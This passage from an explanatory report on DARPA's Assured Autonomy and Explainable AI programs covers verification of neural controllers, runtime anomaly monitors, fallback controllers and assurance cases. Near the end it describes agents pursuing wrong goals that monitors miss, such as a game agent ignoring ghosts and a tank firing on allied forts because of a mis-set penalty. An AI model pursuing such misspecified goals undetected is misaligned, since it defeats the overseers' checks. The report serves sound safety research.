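The new images removed the dependence on clouds and time of day. Even with the third network, though, the aircraft still typically strayed several meters from the centerline at the intersection, and it did worse on the rest of the runway than with the other two networks.

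Adding more images of failures didn't reliably help either. The researchers continued training the first of the new networks on a set that was 20 percent larger. The success rate rose to 85 percent when they added ordinary images, stayed at 82 percent with images from a search that had learned to concentrate on failures, and fell to 73 percent with images that showed only the intersection.

Fremont and colleagues write that a 14 percent failure rate is clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, though TaxiNet was a simple prototype. The improvement may also be smaller outside the simulator. The first network learned from images of the same simulated runway, drawn by the same program that generated its tests.

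Random testing can also miss a rare failure. If a fault appeared once in 100,000 runs, 4,000 runs would have only about a 4 percent chance of revealing it. According to its *Assured Learning*, Galois, a software company in the program, planned to generate tests more systematically, using a symbolic model of the network and its environment to cover as much of the system's behavior as possible. It also planned a training method that would make networks provably correct.

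### Calculating with ranges

*Formal verification* can cover every value of an input by calculating with whole ranges, whereas testing even a thousand values gives no guarantee about the values in between. For example, a neuron might output max(0, 2x − 3), meaning 2x − 3 or zero, whichever is larger. If x is between 1 and 2, then 2x − 3 is between −1 and 1, so the output is between 0 and 1 for every x in that range.

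Errors appear once neurons are combined. Suppose a second neuron outputs max(0, 2x − 2), which is between 0 and 2 for the same x, and the next layer subtracts the first neuron's output from the second's. Calculating with the ranges gives a minimum of 0 − 1 = −1 and a maximum of 2 − 0 = 2, but the real result is always between 0 and 1. The calculated range is three times as wide as the real one because it includes combinations that no single x can produce, such as the first neuron outputting 1 while the second outputs 0. In a deep network, later layers start from ranges that are already too wide.

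Splitting the input can remove this error. For x below 1.5, the first neuron outputs 0, so the result is 2x − 2, which is between 0 and 1. For x above 1.5, the result is (2x − 2) − (2x − 3), which is always 1. Together the two cases give the correct range. But every neuron that can be on or off may double the number of cases, and 300 such neurons have about 10⁹⁰ combinations. Verification tools try to rule out most cases early, but Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues note in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026) that the problem is NP-complete. Every known method can therefore take exponentially long in the worst case.

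### Errors that grow over time

A controller runs many times a second, and the range calculated for one step is the starting point for the next. In a hypothetical example, an aircraft starts within 1 meter of the centerline, and at every step its network exactly halves its distance from the centerline. Its true distance is at most 0.5 meters after the first step, 0.25 after the second, and so on.

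Simple range arithmetic gives a very different answer if it ignores the connection between the position, which is between −1 and 1, and the correction, which is between −0.5 and 0.5. The calculated distance from the line could then be as much as 1.5 meters after one step, 2.25 meters after two, and nearly 58 meters after ten. An attempt to prove the 1.5-meter rule would fail at the second step, although the aircraft is heading smoothly toward the line.

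To limit this growth, a tool has to keep track of how the network's output depends on the vehicle's position. Earlier tools could verify networks with several layers of a few hundred neurons, but most could not also handle the curved equations of a moving vehicle. Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Verisig*, a DARPA-funded project at the University of Pennsylvania, got around this for networks that use the smooth function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). If a neuron's weighted input is $s$, define $g(t)=\sigma(st)$. Then

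$$\frac{dg}{dt}=s\,g\,(1-g),\qquad g(0)=\tfrac12,\qquad g(1)=\sigma(s)$$

The neuron's output is therefore the value of $g$ after it starts at one half and follows this equation for one unit of time. The vehicle's motion also follows equations over time, so an existing tool for such equations can track ranges of values through both the network and the vehicle's motion.

Ivanov and colleagues first tried this on Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a weak car must back up one hill to gather speed for another. It usually counts as solved when a controller averages at least 90 points over 100 trials. They tried to prove that their network, with two hidden layers of 16 neurons, would score at least 90 from *every* starting position between −0.6 and −0.4. They split the positions into 13 ranges because the network behaves very differently depending on where the car starts.

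The proof succeeded for 12 of the ranges, taking 8 to 24 minutes each. It failed for starting positions from −0.60 to −0.59. A failed proof may only mean that the calculated ranges were too wide, so the researchers simulated a start at −0.60. The car earned 88 points, confirming that the network fell short there. An average over 100 random trials could easily have hidden this failure.

Their second example was a simulated quadrotor drone with six variables for its position and velocity relative to a planned path. Its network had two hidden layers of 20 neurons. The researchers proved that the drone would stay within 0.32 meters of the path, and so avoid the obstacles, over 30 control steps. The proof covered starting positions in a square 10 centimeters wide, which they had to split into 16 parts. Each part took between 11 and 59 minutes, and all 16 took about seven and a half hours. The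 proof was difficult partly because the network chose among eight separate actions, so the tool had to follow every possible sequence of choices. Six variables was also well short of the 20 that Neema had set as an illustrative target for the first phase.

### Computer-checked proofs and the MRZR

A proof that covers 30 time steps does not show that a system stays safe after that. Some of the programs' tools instead use *theorem provers*, which check each step of a logical argument by computer and can cover unlimited time. *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2019), DARPA-funded work at Carnegie Mellon, gives a simple example. A robot drives straight toward a point $d$ meters away and must never pass it. It makes a new decision at least every $T$ seconds, and its top speed is $V$. It may drive only if $d\ge TV$ and must otherwise stop.

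If the robot drives, it covers at most $TV$ meters before its next decision, which is no more than the distance left. If it stops, the distance does not change. Either way, a robot that has not passed the point at one decision will not have passed it by the next, and the same argument applies to every later decision. At 2 meters per second with a decision every half second, the robot must stop when less than 1 meter remains. The argument holds for any $T$ and $V$, whether a person or a neural network picks the speed, provided other software enforces the rule.

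Bohrer and colleagues extended this to a robot that accelerates and follows curved paths. They proved that it stays close to its path and keeps to the speed limits. They also proved that it can always reach the next point, because a robot could meet the safety requirements by never moving.

HRL Laboratories, a research company owned by Boeing and General Motors, used computer-checked proofs in a toolkit called ExACT (Expressive Assurance Case Toolkit). HRL's *The ExACT Tools for Safe Autonomy* describes how engineers start with the algorithm and a safety specification, such as not skidding off the road. They add a physics model of the vehicle and prove that a vehicle that follows the algorithm cannot break the specification. Many of these proofs depend on assumptions about the road and the tires.

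A proof that a vehicle can stop in time depends on the friction it assumes. By a standard formula, a vehicle traveling at speed $v$ needs about $v^2/(2\mu g)$ meters to stop, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient and $g$ is 9.81 meters per second squared. At 10 meters per second, that is about 7 meters if $\mu$ is 0.7 and about 17 meters if it is 0.3. A proof that assumes $\mu$ is 0.7 could correctly show that the vehicle stops within 8 meters, but it would not apply to a road where $\mu$ is 0.3.

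In the program's first phase, HRL tested its tools on the Army's Polaris MRZR. According to DARPA, the researchers used the tools to find situations in which a learned component might behave unexpectedly, then reproduced those situations in simulation to confirm that they led to unsafe behavior. After that, they put the tools on the vehicle.

The vehicle carried a LIDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points. A learned component separated the ground points from the rest, which the vehicle could then treat as obstacles. DARPA reports that the team had verified this component against mathematical correctness properties and that it significantly outperformed a baseline system. DARPA doesn't say how large the improvement was. It also doesn't name the properties, so it's unclear how much of the vehicle's obstacle detection the proofs covered.

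### What a proof guarantees

A proof guarantees that a *modeled* system has a named property in every case that the proof covers, as long as its assumptions hold. For Verisig, the general form is

$$x(0)\in X_0\;\Rightarrow\;x(t)\in\text{Safe}\quad\text{for all covered times }t$$

where $x(t)$ is the state of the vehicle at time $t$, $X_0$ is the set of starting states, and "Safe" is the set of states that the specification allows. The guarantee is stronger than any number of successful tests within those limits, and it holds even if training has given the network a different goal from the intended one. Outside them it provides nothing.

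| Proof | Property | Cases covered | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | At least 90 points | Starting positions from −0.59 to −0.40, at rest | The car follows the game's equations |
| Quadrotor | Within 0.32 m of the planned path | A 10 cm square of starting positions, for 30 steps | The drone follows a simplified flight model |
| Ground robot | Close to its path and within speed limits | Every state and setting that the model allows, for unlimited time | Sensing is perfect, the path is safe, and the robot moves nearly as modeled |

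A model's assumptions can fail in ordinary use. When Bohrer and colleagues tested their robot model in a realistic driving simulator, more aggressive controllers broke its assumptions more often. Monitoring software can detect some of these failures while a vehicle operates.

### Specifying perception

The ground robot's proof assumes that the chosen path is safe. If a planner overlooks a rock, the robot can follow the path into the rock without violating any property that the researchers proved. Some component of the vehicle has to recognize the rock, and that recognition is the hardest part to specify.

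Engineers can write precise rules for ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions, because its five inputs describe the state of the aircraft. A rule can specify a range of states and the acceptable advice for them. Engineers can't write a similar rule for a network that detects obstacles in camera images, because its inputs are pixel brightness values and nobody has a formula that picks out exactly the images that contain an obstacle.

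The taxiing study avoided the problem of defining a centerline in terms of pixels by specifying what the whole aircraft should do. The simulator always has the aircraft's true position, so the researchers could use it to check the 1.5-meter rule. This approach works well for testing, but a proof would have to cover every image the camera might produce.

Other researchers replace the camera with a second network that generates images. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes a benchmark in which such a generator feeds images to a controller for a taxiing aircraft. The combined network has only four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centerline, its heading, and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. A verifier can cover all values of these inputs within a given range, but the result applies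 only to images the generator can produce. If the generator had never learned to produce the aircraft's shadow, for example, the proof would not cover images that include it.

A common substitute for correctness is *robustness to small changes* (different from VerifAI's robustness score), which requires a network to keep its answer when the input changes slightly. *Robustness verification of semantic segmentation neural networks using relaxed reachability*, included in the program's tool portal, applies this idea to networks that label every part of an image. The permitted changes can be very small. Kaulen and colleagues describe a benchmark for indoor robots in which the camera moves by a hundredth of a millimeter or turns by 0.00025 degrees. The test also doesn't require the original answer to be right, so a network that reliably mistakes a person for open road would pass.

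LIDAR makes the problem easier because its points have measured positions, so engineers can define "ground" partly by geometry. A specification might require, for example, that the network never label a point half a meter above the ground plane as ground. The vehicle still has to find that plane. *Certified Control* (2021) describes an architecture in which a small verified program checks the main controller's proposals. Its ground-finding algorithm could not handle steep slopes or very uneven surfaces, and it was too complex to verify easily, so the researchers had to trust it without a proof. HRL's ground-sorting component handled a useful part of perception, but even correct labels for every point would not distinguish a bush the vehicle could push through from a person.

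### The scale reached by 2026

Verification of neural networks in isolation has improved a great deal since the program began. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters each. Verifying a single property originally took from seconds to days, and some attempts never finished. The 2025 competition allowed 116 seconds. Its benchmarks also included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, although the properties to be verified for that network concern changes to particular images, in some cases to a single pixel.

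The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. One family of benchmark networks has up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and most of their weights are zero. Another benchmark consisted of two image classifiers with at most 76,000 parameters each. Both were transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, and their designers had shrunk them because transformers are hard to verify. The shrunken networks classified only about 60 percent of ordinary test images correctly.

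The winning tool in 2025 settled 2,575 questions in the main part of the competition, 1,493 with a proof and 1,082 with a *counterexample*, an input that breaks the specification. Under the strictest scoring, three of the seven tools gave wrong answers or failed to supply a valid counterexample, one of them 55 times. A proof can be wrong if the software that produced it has errors, which is one reason to use theorem provers that check every step.

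Rounding also causes errors, because many verifiers reason about exact numbers while a network in use rounds its calculations. The organizers found in 2025 that the same counterexample could break a specification on one computer and satisfy it on another. For the next competition, which 13 tools entered, they fixed the reference software and tightened the rules. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) write that the new rules still cannot settle cases at the edge of a specification, and they call neural-network verification an open problem.

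Networks that control a moving vehicle remain much smaller. In the 2026 competition that Sasaki and colleagues describe, four tools worked on 12 benchmarks. One was a cruise controller with five layers of 20 neurons, which had to keep a safe distance for five seconds after the car in front braked. The largest network for a simplified model of a car had 500 neurons in one hidden layer, and the tools had to cover starting positions that varied by only 0.05 in each direction.

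## Monitoring a learning system while it operates

Because proofs rest on assumptions and tests cover only simulated conditions, Assured Autonomy also wanted software that could keep checking a vehicle's assurance in operation. The checks form a loop:

1. A *runtime monitor* gives a score to the current input, or to the behavior of the network or the vehicle.
2. A decision rule compares the score with a limit.
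3. If the score passes the limit, a *fallback controller*, which is simpler and easier to trust, takes over from the learned component.
4. Software updates the assurance case, so that the safety argument matches the current conditions.

Suppose an aircraft uses a camera to steer itself while taxiing, and it enters fog after training only on images without fog. The monitor's score for how unusual the images are passes the limit, and the fallback controller stops the aircraft. In the assurance case, the claim that the aircraft can follow the centerline then counts as unsupported until the fog lifts.

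### Scoring an unfamiliar input

Vanderbilt's team built monitors with *conformal anomaly detection*, which compares a new input with a stored sample of normal ones. Engineers split their normal data into two parts. They use the first to build a function that scores how strange an input is. They then score every example in the second part, the *calibration set*, and store the results. In operation, the monitor scores each new input and calculates a p-value:

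$$p=\frac{(\text{number of calibration scores}\ge\text{new score})+1}{(\text{number of calibration scores})+1}$$

If 9 of 99 calibration scores are at least as large as the new score, p is (9 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 0.10. The added ones count the new input as a member of the group. If the new score is larger than all 99, p is 0.01. In *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Cai and Koutsoukos (2020) use the plain fraction, which here gives 9/99, or 0.09. With the 2,040 calibration images in their main experiment, the difference hardly matters.

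The p-value can be used to limit false alarms. If the new input comes from the same conditions as the calibration set, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100. It is among the five largest 5 percent of the time, so a monitor that raises an alarm when p is 0.05 or less gives a false alarm on about 5 percent of normal inputs. This is true even if the scoring function is poor, but a poor function makes the monitor miss strange inputs, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

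A 5 percent rate is still far too high for a camera that takes 20 pictures a second, because it means one false alarm per second on average. Cai and Koutsoukos therefore combine several p-values into one number, called a *martingale*:

$$M=\int_0^1\prod_{i=1}^{N}\epsilon\,p_i^{\,\epsilon-1}\,d\epsilon$$

For example, with ε = ½, each p-value contributes a factor of 1/(2√p), which is 0.5 when p is 1, 1 when p is 0.25, and 5 when p is 0.01. On normal inputs, the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the factors average 1, so the product does not tend to grow. Ten p-values of 0.01 in a row multiply it by almost 10 million. The integral averages the product over all values of ε, so nobody has to choose one.

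Comparing each picture with thousands of stored ones would take too long, so Cai and Koutsoukos trained neural networks to do the scoring. They tried two kinds:

- A *variational autoencoder* compresses a picture into a short code and redraws it from the code. It has practiced only on normal pictures, so it redraws strange ones badly, and the score is the squared difference between the picture and the copy. The code includes some randomness, so the monitor can redraw one picture ten times and get ten p-values.
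- *Deep support vector data description* (SVDD) learns to turn every normal picture into a point near a fixed center. The score is the squared distance from that center. Each picture gives only one p-value, so the monitor combines the most recent pictures.

### Rain, a road sign and painted lines

Cai and Koutsoukos tested both monitors on an emergency braking system in CARLA, a driving simulator. A network estimated the distance to a stopped car from camera images, and a reinforcement learning agent chose how hard to brake. The moving car approached at 90 to 100 kilometers per hour from about 100 meters away and had to stop 1 to 3 meters short of the stopped car.

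The simulator's rain setting, which runs from 0 to 100, changed only the images, not the tires' grip. The networks had trained on settings up to 20, and the rain rose past that level in 92 of 200 test runs. In one of those runs, the distance estimate was wrong by almost 11 meters and the car crashed.

| Monitor | False alarms in 108 normal runs | Missed alarms in 92 runs with heavier rain | Average delay |
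|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0 to 2 | 0 | 0.9 to 1.0 seconds |
| SVDD | 0 to 2 | 0 | 0.6 to 1.0 seconds |

The ranges cover six settings of each monitor. Cai and Koutsoukos measured the delay from the moment the rain passed 20. At 95 kilometers per hour, the car covers 16 to 28 meters during that delay. They ended each run at the first alarm, so the experiment shows that the monitors detected the rain, but not that a fallback controller could still have stopped the car.

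The false-alarm counts also come from very little driving. One of the runs described lasted 7 seconds. If the others were similar, the 108 normal runs add up to about 13 minutes, and a monitor that raised no false alarms in that time could still raise several a day.

Computing time was also a constraint. The autoencoder took 19 to 75 milliseconds per picture, depending on how many copies it drew, and the slowest setting could not keep up with a new picture every 50 milliseconds. SVDD took about 2 milliseconds, less than the network it monitored. These times matter because Neema's target is for monitoring to eventually use only a tenth of a vehicle's computing resources.

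The monitors responded to unusual pictures, which did not always lead to a crash. During one normal run, the autoencoder's score rose as the car passed a speed limit sign, which the autoencoder could not redraw accurately. In a second experiment, the researchers painted black lines on the simulated road to mislead a self-driving network. The monitors raised an alarm in all 105 runs, but the car crashed in only 69. Cai and Koutsoukos left open how to tell from the pictures alone which runs would end in a crash.

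Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that researchers should judge a monitor by whether it discards wrong predictions, not by how well it detects unfamiliar inputs, because a network can be right about an unfamiliar input and wrong about a familiar one. In their experiments on standard datasets, very good scores for detecting unfamiliar inputs could give a false impression of safety.

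A related Vanderbilt method does monitor predictions. In *Assurance Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (2020), Boursinos and Koutsoukos used the same conformal approach to limit a network's error rate. Keeping to that limit means that for some inputs the system can't give an accurate prediction, and something else has to decide. In *Assurance Monitoring of Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems Using Inductive Conformal Prediction* (2021), they trained a network to reduce each input to a small summary, which made the calculation fast enough for real-time use.

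### Checking the assumptions behind a proof

A University of Pennsylvania group monitored the assumptions of a proof about a system rather than checking for unfamiliar inputs, which do not necessarily invalidate the proof. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car that sees an unusual image of a stop sign. It is unclear how much the image weakens a guarantee that the car will avoid collisions.

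In one method, researchers first verify a vehicle and write down the conditions under which the proof holds, such as a range of positions and a limit on sensor noise. They then build a monitor for each condition that estimates the probability that it holds, and adjust the monitors on recorded data until the estimates match how often the conditions hold. Finally, they combine the estimates into a probability that the guarantee applies. If the position is within range with probability 0.9 and the noise is within its limit with probability 0.8, and the two are independent, the guarantee applies with probability 0.72.

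They tested this on the Mountain Car exercise and on a simulated undersea vehicle that follows a pipeline, using a simulator that Northrop Grumman helped develop. The table shows how well each monitor predicted whether a run would be safe. Each number is the chance that a monitor gives higher confidence to a safe case than to an unsafe one, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Monitor | Mountain Car | Undersea vehicle |
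|---|---|---|
| Weaker single monitor | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Better single monitor | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Product of the two | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Bayesian combination, learned from data | 0.76 | 0.92 |

For the undersea vehicle, the product barely improved on the better monitor. The Bayesian combination separated safe from unsafe cases best there, but its probabilities were less accurate than the product's in both exercises.

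Ruchkin and colleagues treat overconfidence as worse than underconfidence because missing an alarm is unsafe, unlike raising a false one. Squaring the product removed nearly all of the overconfidence for the undersea vehicle, but it raised the average error in the estimated probability from 0.11 to 0.24. The method's usefulness also depends on how many conditions the safety proof covers. If engineers could prove safety only for perfect sensors, the monitor would raise an alarm almost all the time.

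HRL's monitor on the Army's MRZR measured how far the vehicle departed from the mathematical model used in its proofs. Galois planned to write monitors in CoPilot, a language it had created with NASA. If an assumption made during design failed, Galois's software would reassess the level of assurance and then inform the user or change the vehicle's behavior.

### The aircraft exercise

Experimenters tried the first three steps of the loop on Boeing's small test aircraft at an airfield. DARPA reports that the tools detected an obstacle while the aircraft was taxiing and chose a route around it. When the experimenters added noise to the camera feed or obscured it, the tools detected this and stopped the aircraft until it could safely continue. DARPA doesn't give the number of trials, the delays or the false alarms, so the exercise shows that these steps can work on a real aircraft but not how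 reliably.

Collins Aerospace, which worked on the same problem, described its monitors in more detail in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020). In that design, conventional software estimates the centerline's position independently of the taxiing network.

| Monitor | What it does | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up velocity readings to estimate the distance from the centerline | First choice |
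| Computer vision | Finds the painted line by detecting edges and patterns | When GPS is missing or less accurate; also to reset the GPS estimate |
| Inertial | Adds up acceleration readings from the last good position | When the other two are unavailable |
| Network confidence | Compares the camera image with the training data | To recover after a temporary slowdown or stop |

The software then issues one of three commands: normal, slow or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate, which avoids needless stops on the runway. Collins tested the system at 4 p.m. with a network it had deliberately trained badly, using only morning images. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe, and they did so again at noon with a network trained only on afternoon images.

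The first three monitors measure the aircraft's position rather than how unusual the camera image is, so they can catch an error regardless of its cause. But this works only because engineers have other ways to find a centerline. Cofer asked whether monitors and backups can always be easier to verify than the network they protect. Engineers may have no such alternative to a network that recognizes obstacles of any shape. The backups also become less accurate the longer they are used. If the inertial sensor had a constant error of 0.05 meters per second squared, its position estimate would be off by 2.5 meters after ten seconds, more than Boeing's 1.5-meter limit.

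### Handing over in time

A fallback controller takes over in whatever situation the learned component has created. In a made-up example, an aircraft taxis at 10 meters per second, pointed 10 degrees away from the centerline. The monitor raises an alarm after one second, and the fallback controller then brakes in a straight line at 2 meters per second squared. The aircraft travels 10 meters before the alarm and 25 meters while braking, which takes it about 6 meters sideways. If the runway's edge is 4 meters away when the error starts, the aircraft will leave the runway even if the monitor works as designed. Collins reduced this danger by basing the decision on where the aircraft would stop rather than its current position.

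Berkeley's "eyes-closed" safety kernel, which DARPA mentions in connection with the aircraft exercise, deals with the same problem when a sensor fails. *Eyes-Closed Safety Kernels* (2020) defines the kernel as the set of all situations in which a vehicle can stay safe even if it can no longer observe an outside factor, such as another car. The calculation treats that factor as an opponent that always makes the worst possible move for the vehicle.

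For example, a car at 10 meters per second needs about 7 meters to stop on a dry road. If the car ahead could stop instantly at any moment, a gap of 10 meters is inside the kernel and a gap of 5 meters is outside it. On a slippery road, where the car needs 17 meters to stop, both gaps are outside. A car that follows at 5 meters may do well for hours while its camera works, but if the camera fails, it has no safe fallback. The car therefore has to stay inside the kernel even when nothing has gone wrong, which reduces performance somewhat on every trip.

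### Collision avoidance in flight

An aircraft in flight, unlike one on a runway, can't stop when the system is uncertain. The program's second phase included a challenge problem with this constraint, in which a learned component had to keep an aircraft well clear of other traffic.

Boeing used reinforcement learning to build a system that carries a library of avoidance routes calculated in advance, which suits small, fast drones that can't run a route planner on board. Boeing demonstrated the system live in 2021 at Grant County International Airport in Washington State. According to *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (2023), it had a relatively high number of failures and needs an assurance monitor running on top of it.

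Collins built a monitor for a neural network that helps aircraft avoid each other. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes demonstrations with two Boeing aircraft, one serving as the intruder. The network and a conventional backup planner each propose a route around the intruder. The software predicts the paths of both aircraft, checks whether each plan keeps them far enough apart, and selects one. The demonstrations included a moving storm cell and a deliberately defective network.

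Cofer's slides don't give success rates, but they do give a reason for caution about the network. Collins found through formal analysis that it did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. The monitor also relies on assumptions about how the other aircraft will behave, and an unexpected turn by that aircraft can make both plans unsafe.

### The undersea vehicle and the ALC toolchain

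The first-phase undersea demonstration tested what a learned component could do for a mission. Northrop Grumman's vehicle had to follow a set path during its inspection without a map of the area. DARPA reports that the vehicle needed only basic guidance, where operators would previously have written detailed, multi-step instructions, and that it did in one mission what would typically take several, significantly reducing the time and energy required. DARPA gives no figures for these efficiency gains. It says the vehicle navigated safely but doesn't describe any fault that a monitor caught.

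Vanderbilt developed the ALC (Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-physical systems) toolchain for this work. Engineers use it to draw the vehicle's architecture, collect data, train, test and verify learned components, and install the software. *Workflow Automation for Cyber Physical System Development Processes* (2020) describes an addition that runs a sequence of these steps automatically. Without it, developers had to pass files between tools and convert them by hand.

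The toolchain also holds the assurance case, which engineers draw as a tree. A broad goal at the top, such as "the vehicle avoids collisions", branches into narrower goals, and each branch ends in evidence. *A Methodology for Automating Assurance Case Generation* (2020) describes how a node in the tree can link directly to an architecture model, a test result or a formal proof. If engineers retrain a network, they can use these links to see which parts of the argument relied on tests of the old one.

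### Estimating risk while the vehicle runs

Vanderbilt's *ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) connects such a tree to the monitors. It starts from a *bow-tie diagram*, a standard safety-engineering chart with a dangerous event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Barriers between them are the measures that stop one from leading to the next. For a simulated car, the causes were pedestrians and other vehicles in its path. The first barrier was the driving network, and the second was a radar-based automatic emergency brake.

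The expected rate of collisions is the rate at which a cause occurs, multiplied by the probability that each barrier fails under current conditions $s$:

$$R(\text{collision}\mid s)=R(\text{cause}\mid s)\,\bigl(1-P(b_1\mid s)\bigr)\bigl(1-P(b_2\mid s)\bigr)$$

In an invented example, a car encounters a slow vehicle once a minute. In clear weather the network handles 95 percent of these cases and the brake handles 98 percent of the rest, so the car has 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001 collisions per minute, or one in about 17 hours. A blocked camera might reduce the network's figure to 60 percent, and heavy rain might reduce the brake's to 80 percent. If both happen at once, the rate rises to 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 collisions per minute, or one every 12 or 13 minutes.

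Hartsell and colleagues used simulated scenes to estimate how reliably each barrier works. If a barrier failed in $k$ of $n$ scenes, they set its probability of success at $1-(k+1)/(n+2)$. A barrier with no failures in eight scenes gets 0.9 rather than 1, because eight scenes are too few to show that it never fails. During operation, detectors for blurred and blocked cameras and a conformal monitor for unusual scenes supply the current conditions.

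In 600 simulated runs, estimated risk correlated strongly with actual collisions. Each risk calculation took 0.3 milliseconds on average, not counting the monitors' running time. In one run, the researchers made the camera images much brighter at 27 seconds and the car crashed at 38 seconds, which left at most 11 seconds to act on a warning. They also applied the method to a simulated undersea vehicle, but those results are preliminary.

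The estimate can be far too low if the barriers fail for a shared reason that the monitors don't detect. If the brake missed every vehicle that the network missed, the rate in the bad-weather example would be 0.4 per minute instead of 0.08. These prototypes crashed often enough in random scenes to supply plenty of data, but Hartsell and colleagues acknowledge that a more refined vehicle, which would crash less often, would need a more targeted search.

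### Assurance cases that change

In the last step of the loop, ReSonAte uses the risk estimate to update the assurance case, which includes the goal that the risk from a hazard is acceptable. When the estimate exceeds a threshold, ReSonAte marks that goal as invalid, and a contingency plan stops the car or brings the undersea vehicle to the surface. The goal's status can change in a fraction of a second, but the argument around it stays as the engineers wrote it. Encountering a hazard that is missing from the diagrams does not change the status of any goal.

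Safety engineers have a reason to be wary of updating an assurance case after approval. Denney, Menzies and Pai note in *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2023) that a traditional case exists to justify approving a system for service, so a need to change the argument later suggests that it was invalid to begin with. But if a system keeps learning, an argument that was right on the day of approval can become wrong. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) developed a numerical measure of assurance and applied it to an aviation system. It recognized this problem but left updates during operation to future work. In 2023, Denney and colleagues still listed updating the assurance case as current work.

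The program made more progress on detecting trouble and switching controllers than on revising the safety argument, and more recent research describes the same gap. *I came, I saw, I certified* (2024) argues that a safety case that changes during operation raises the new problem of how to maintain confidence in it. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) finds that methods for updating safety arguments during operation are generally only weakly linked to design-time verification results.

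### Wrong outcomes on familiar inputs

An anomaly score measures how unfamiliar an input is, so it can't show whether the system is pursuing the right outcome. For example, a monitor would raise no alarm as the Ms. Pac-Man agent that ignored ghosts kept losing lives. Ghosts appear throughout the game, so a calibration set from it would contain many of them, and the screens just before a ghost catches the player would get ordinary p-values.

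The tank that attacks the largest object is harder to classify. If no training map had a large allied fort, the monitor might usefully flag the first map that does, but it would respond the same way to an unusual map on which the tank behaved perfectly. If the training maps did include large allied forts, and the tank learned to fire on them because the designers had set the penalty too low, the monitor would not flag those maps because they would be familiar. Scoring the tank's actions instead of its inputs wouldn't help if the examples of normal behavior came from the tank's own play, since they would include firing on large allies.

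A monitor that checks a specification can do better. Collins's GPS monitor would detect an aircraft leaving the centerline whether the cause was fog or a network that had learned to steer toward something else. But if the tank was ordered to attack the nearest enemy fort and attacked the largest one instead, a rule against firing on allies would not stop it, and an anomaly monitor would not raise an alarm on a familiar map.

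## How the programs were judged at the end and what stayed in use

Explainable AI ended in 2021, and that year four people who had helped run it published an editorial assessing it in the journal *Applied AI Letters*. David Gunning had created the program and managed it until 2019, when Matt Turek took over. Eric Vorm had led the evaluation, and Jennifer Wang had given DARPA technical support as a contractor. They were judging their own program and presented no new data, so their admissions carry more weight than their praise. They admitted, for instance, that the computational model of explanation had been "a bridge too far".

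### What Explainable AI's managers concluded

DARPA had started from the assumption that accuracy and explainability pull against each other. By the end, the four authors reported evidence that training a system to explain itself can also improve its performance. Ordinary training reduces one error, the gap between the system's answers and the correct ones. A system that learns to explain has a second error to reduce:

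$$L=L_{\text{answer}}+\lambda\,L_{\text{explanation}}$$

The second term measures how far the system's explanations are from ones that people supplied, and λ sets how much that counts.

Suppose every cat in a set of training pictures is sitting on a sofa. A network that detects sofas gets every answer right, so the first term does nothing to correct it. If people have also outlined each cat and the network must reproduce the outlines, a sofa detector does badly on the second term. Training then pushes the network toward features of the cat itself, and it should do better on pictures of cats outdoors.

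The gain in this example comes from the outlines, which are extra information about the pictures. To attribute the gain to the explanations, researchers would have to give an ordinary network the same information in some other form and compare the two. Better accuracy also wouldn't show that the explanations are true. The network could draw the outline with some of its neurons and still answer "cat" because of the sofa, since nothing in the sum ties the outline to the answer. The paper cautioned that explainability may not help in every case, and it gave no figures for the size of the gain.

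They also concluded that there was no universal solution to explainability, because different users need different explanations. A system that could adjust its explanations to each user was still well beyond the state of the art. A team with a new system and new users therefore has to test a method on those users, even if it worked elsewhere.

Measurement is a bottleneck for explainable AI. "DARPA's explainable AI (XAI) program: A retrospective" calls user studies the gold standard, and the program's own studies had about 12,700 participants. But the paper also says that explanations won't become a core capability of machine learning until developers have measures that are well understood and easy to apply. Few developers can run a psychological experiment for every new version of a model, and the program did not produce a simpler test that predicts the results. According to the paper, the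 most effective teams combined computer scientists with psychologists or specialists in human-computer interaction.

According to the program's retrospective, the popular press was full of speculation about superintelligence and a coming AI apocalypse in 2015, when DARPA was planning XAI, but by 2021 the apocalypse had "faded from an imminent danger to a distant curiosity". That remark went well beyond the program's evidence. The teams had worked on systems such as image classifiers, game-playing agents and simulated vehicles, and their experiments could not show how dangerous a much more capable system would be. The remark is best read as a comment on the mood of the time.

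### Judgments from outside

People outside the programs seem to have published few verdicts on either one as a whole. The Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office oversees realistic testing of weapons, was an obvious candidate to judge them, and the office posted a short page on each program in May 2022. DOT&E's *XAI* (2022) repeats the program's goal of a portfolio of methods that trade performance against explainability in different ways. It contains no judgment of whether DARPA achieved that goal, although the program had ended the year before.

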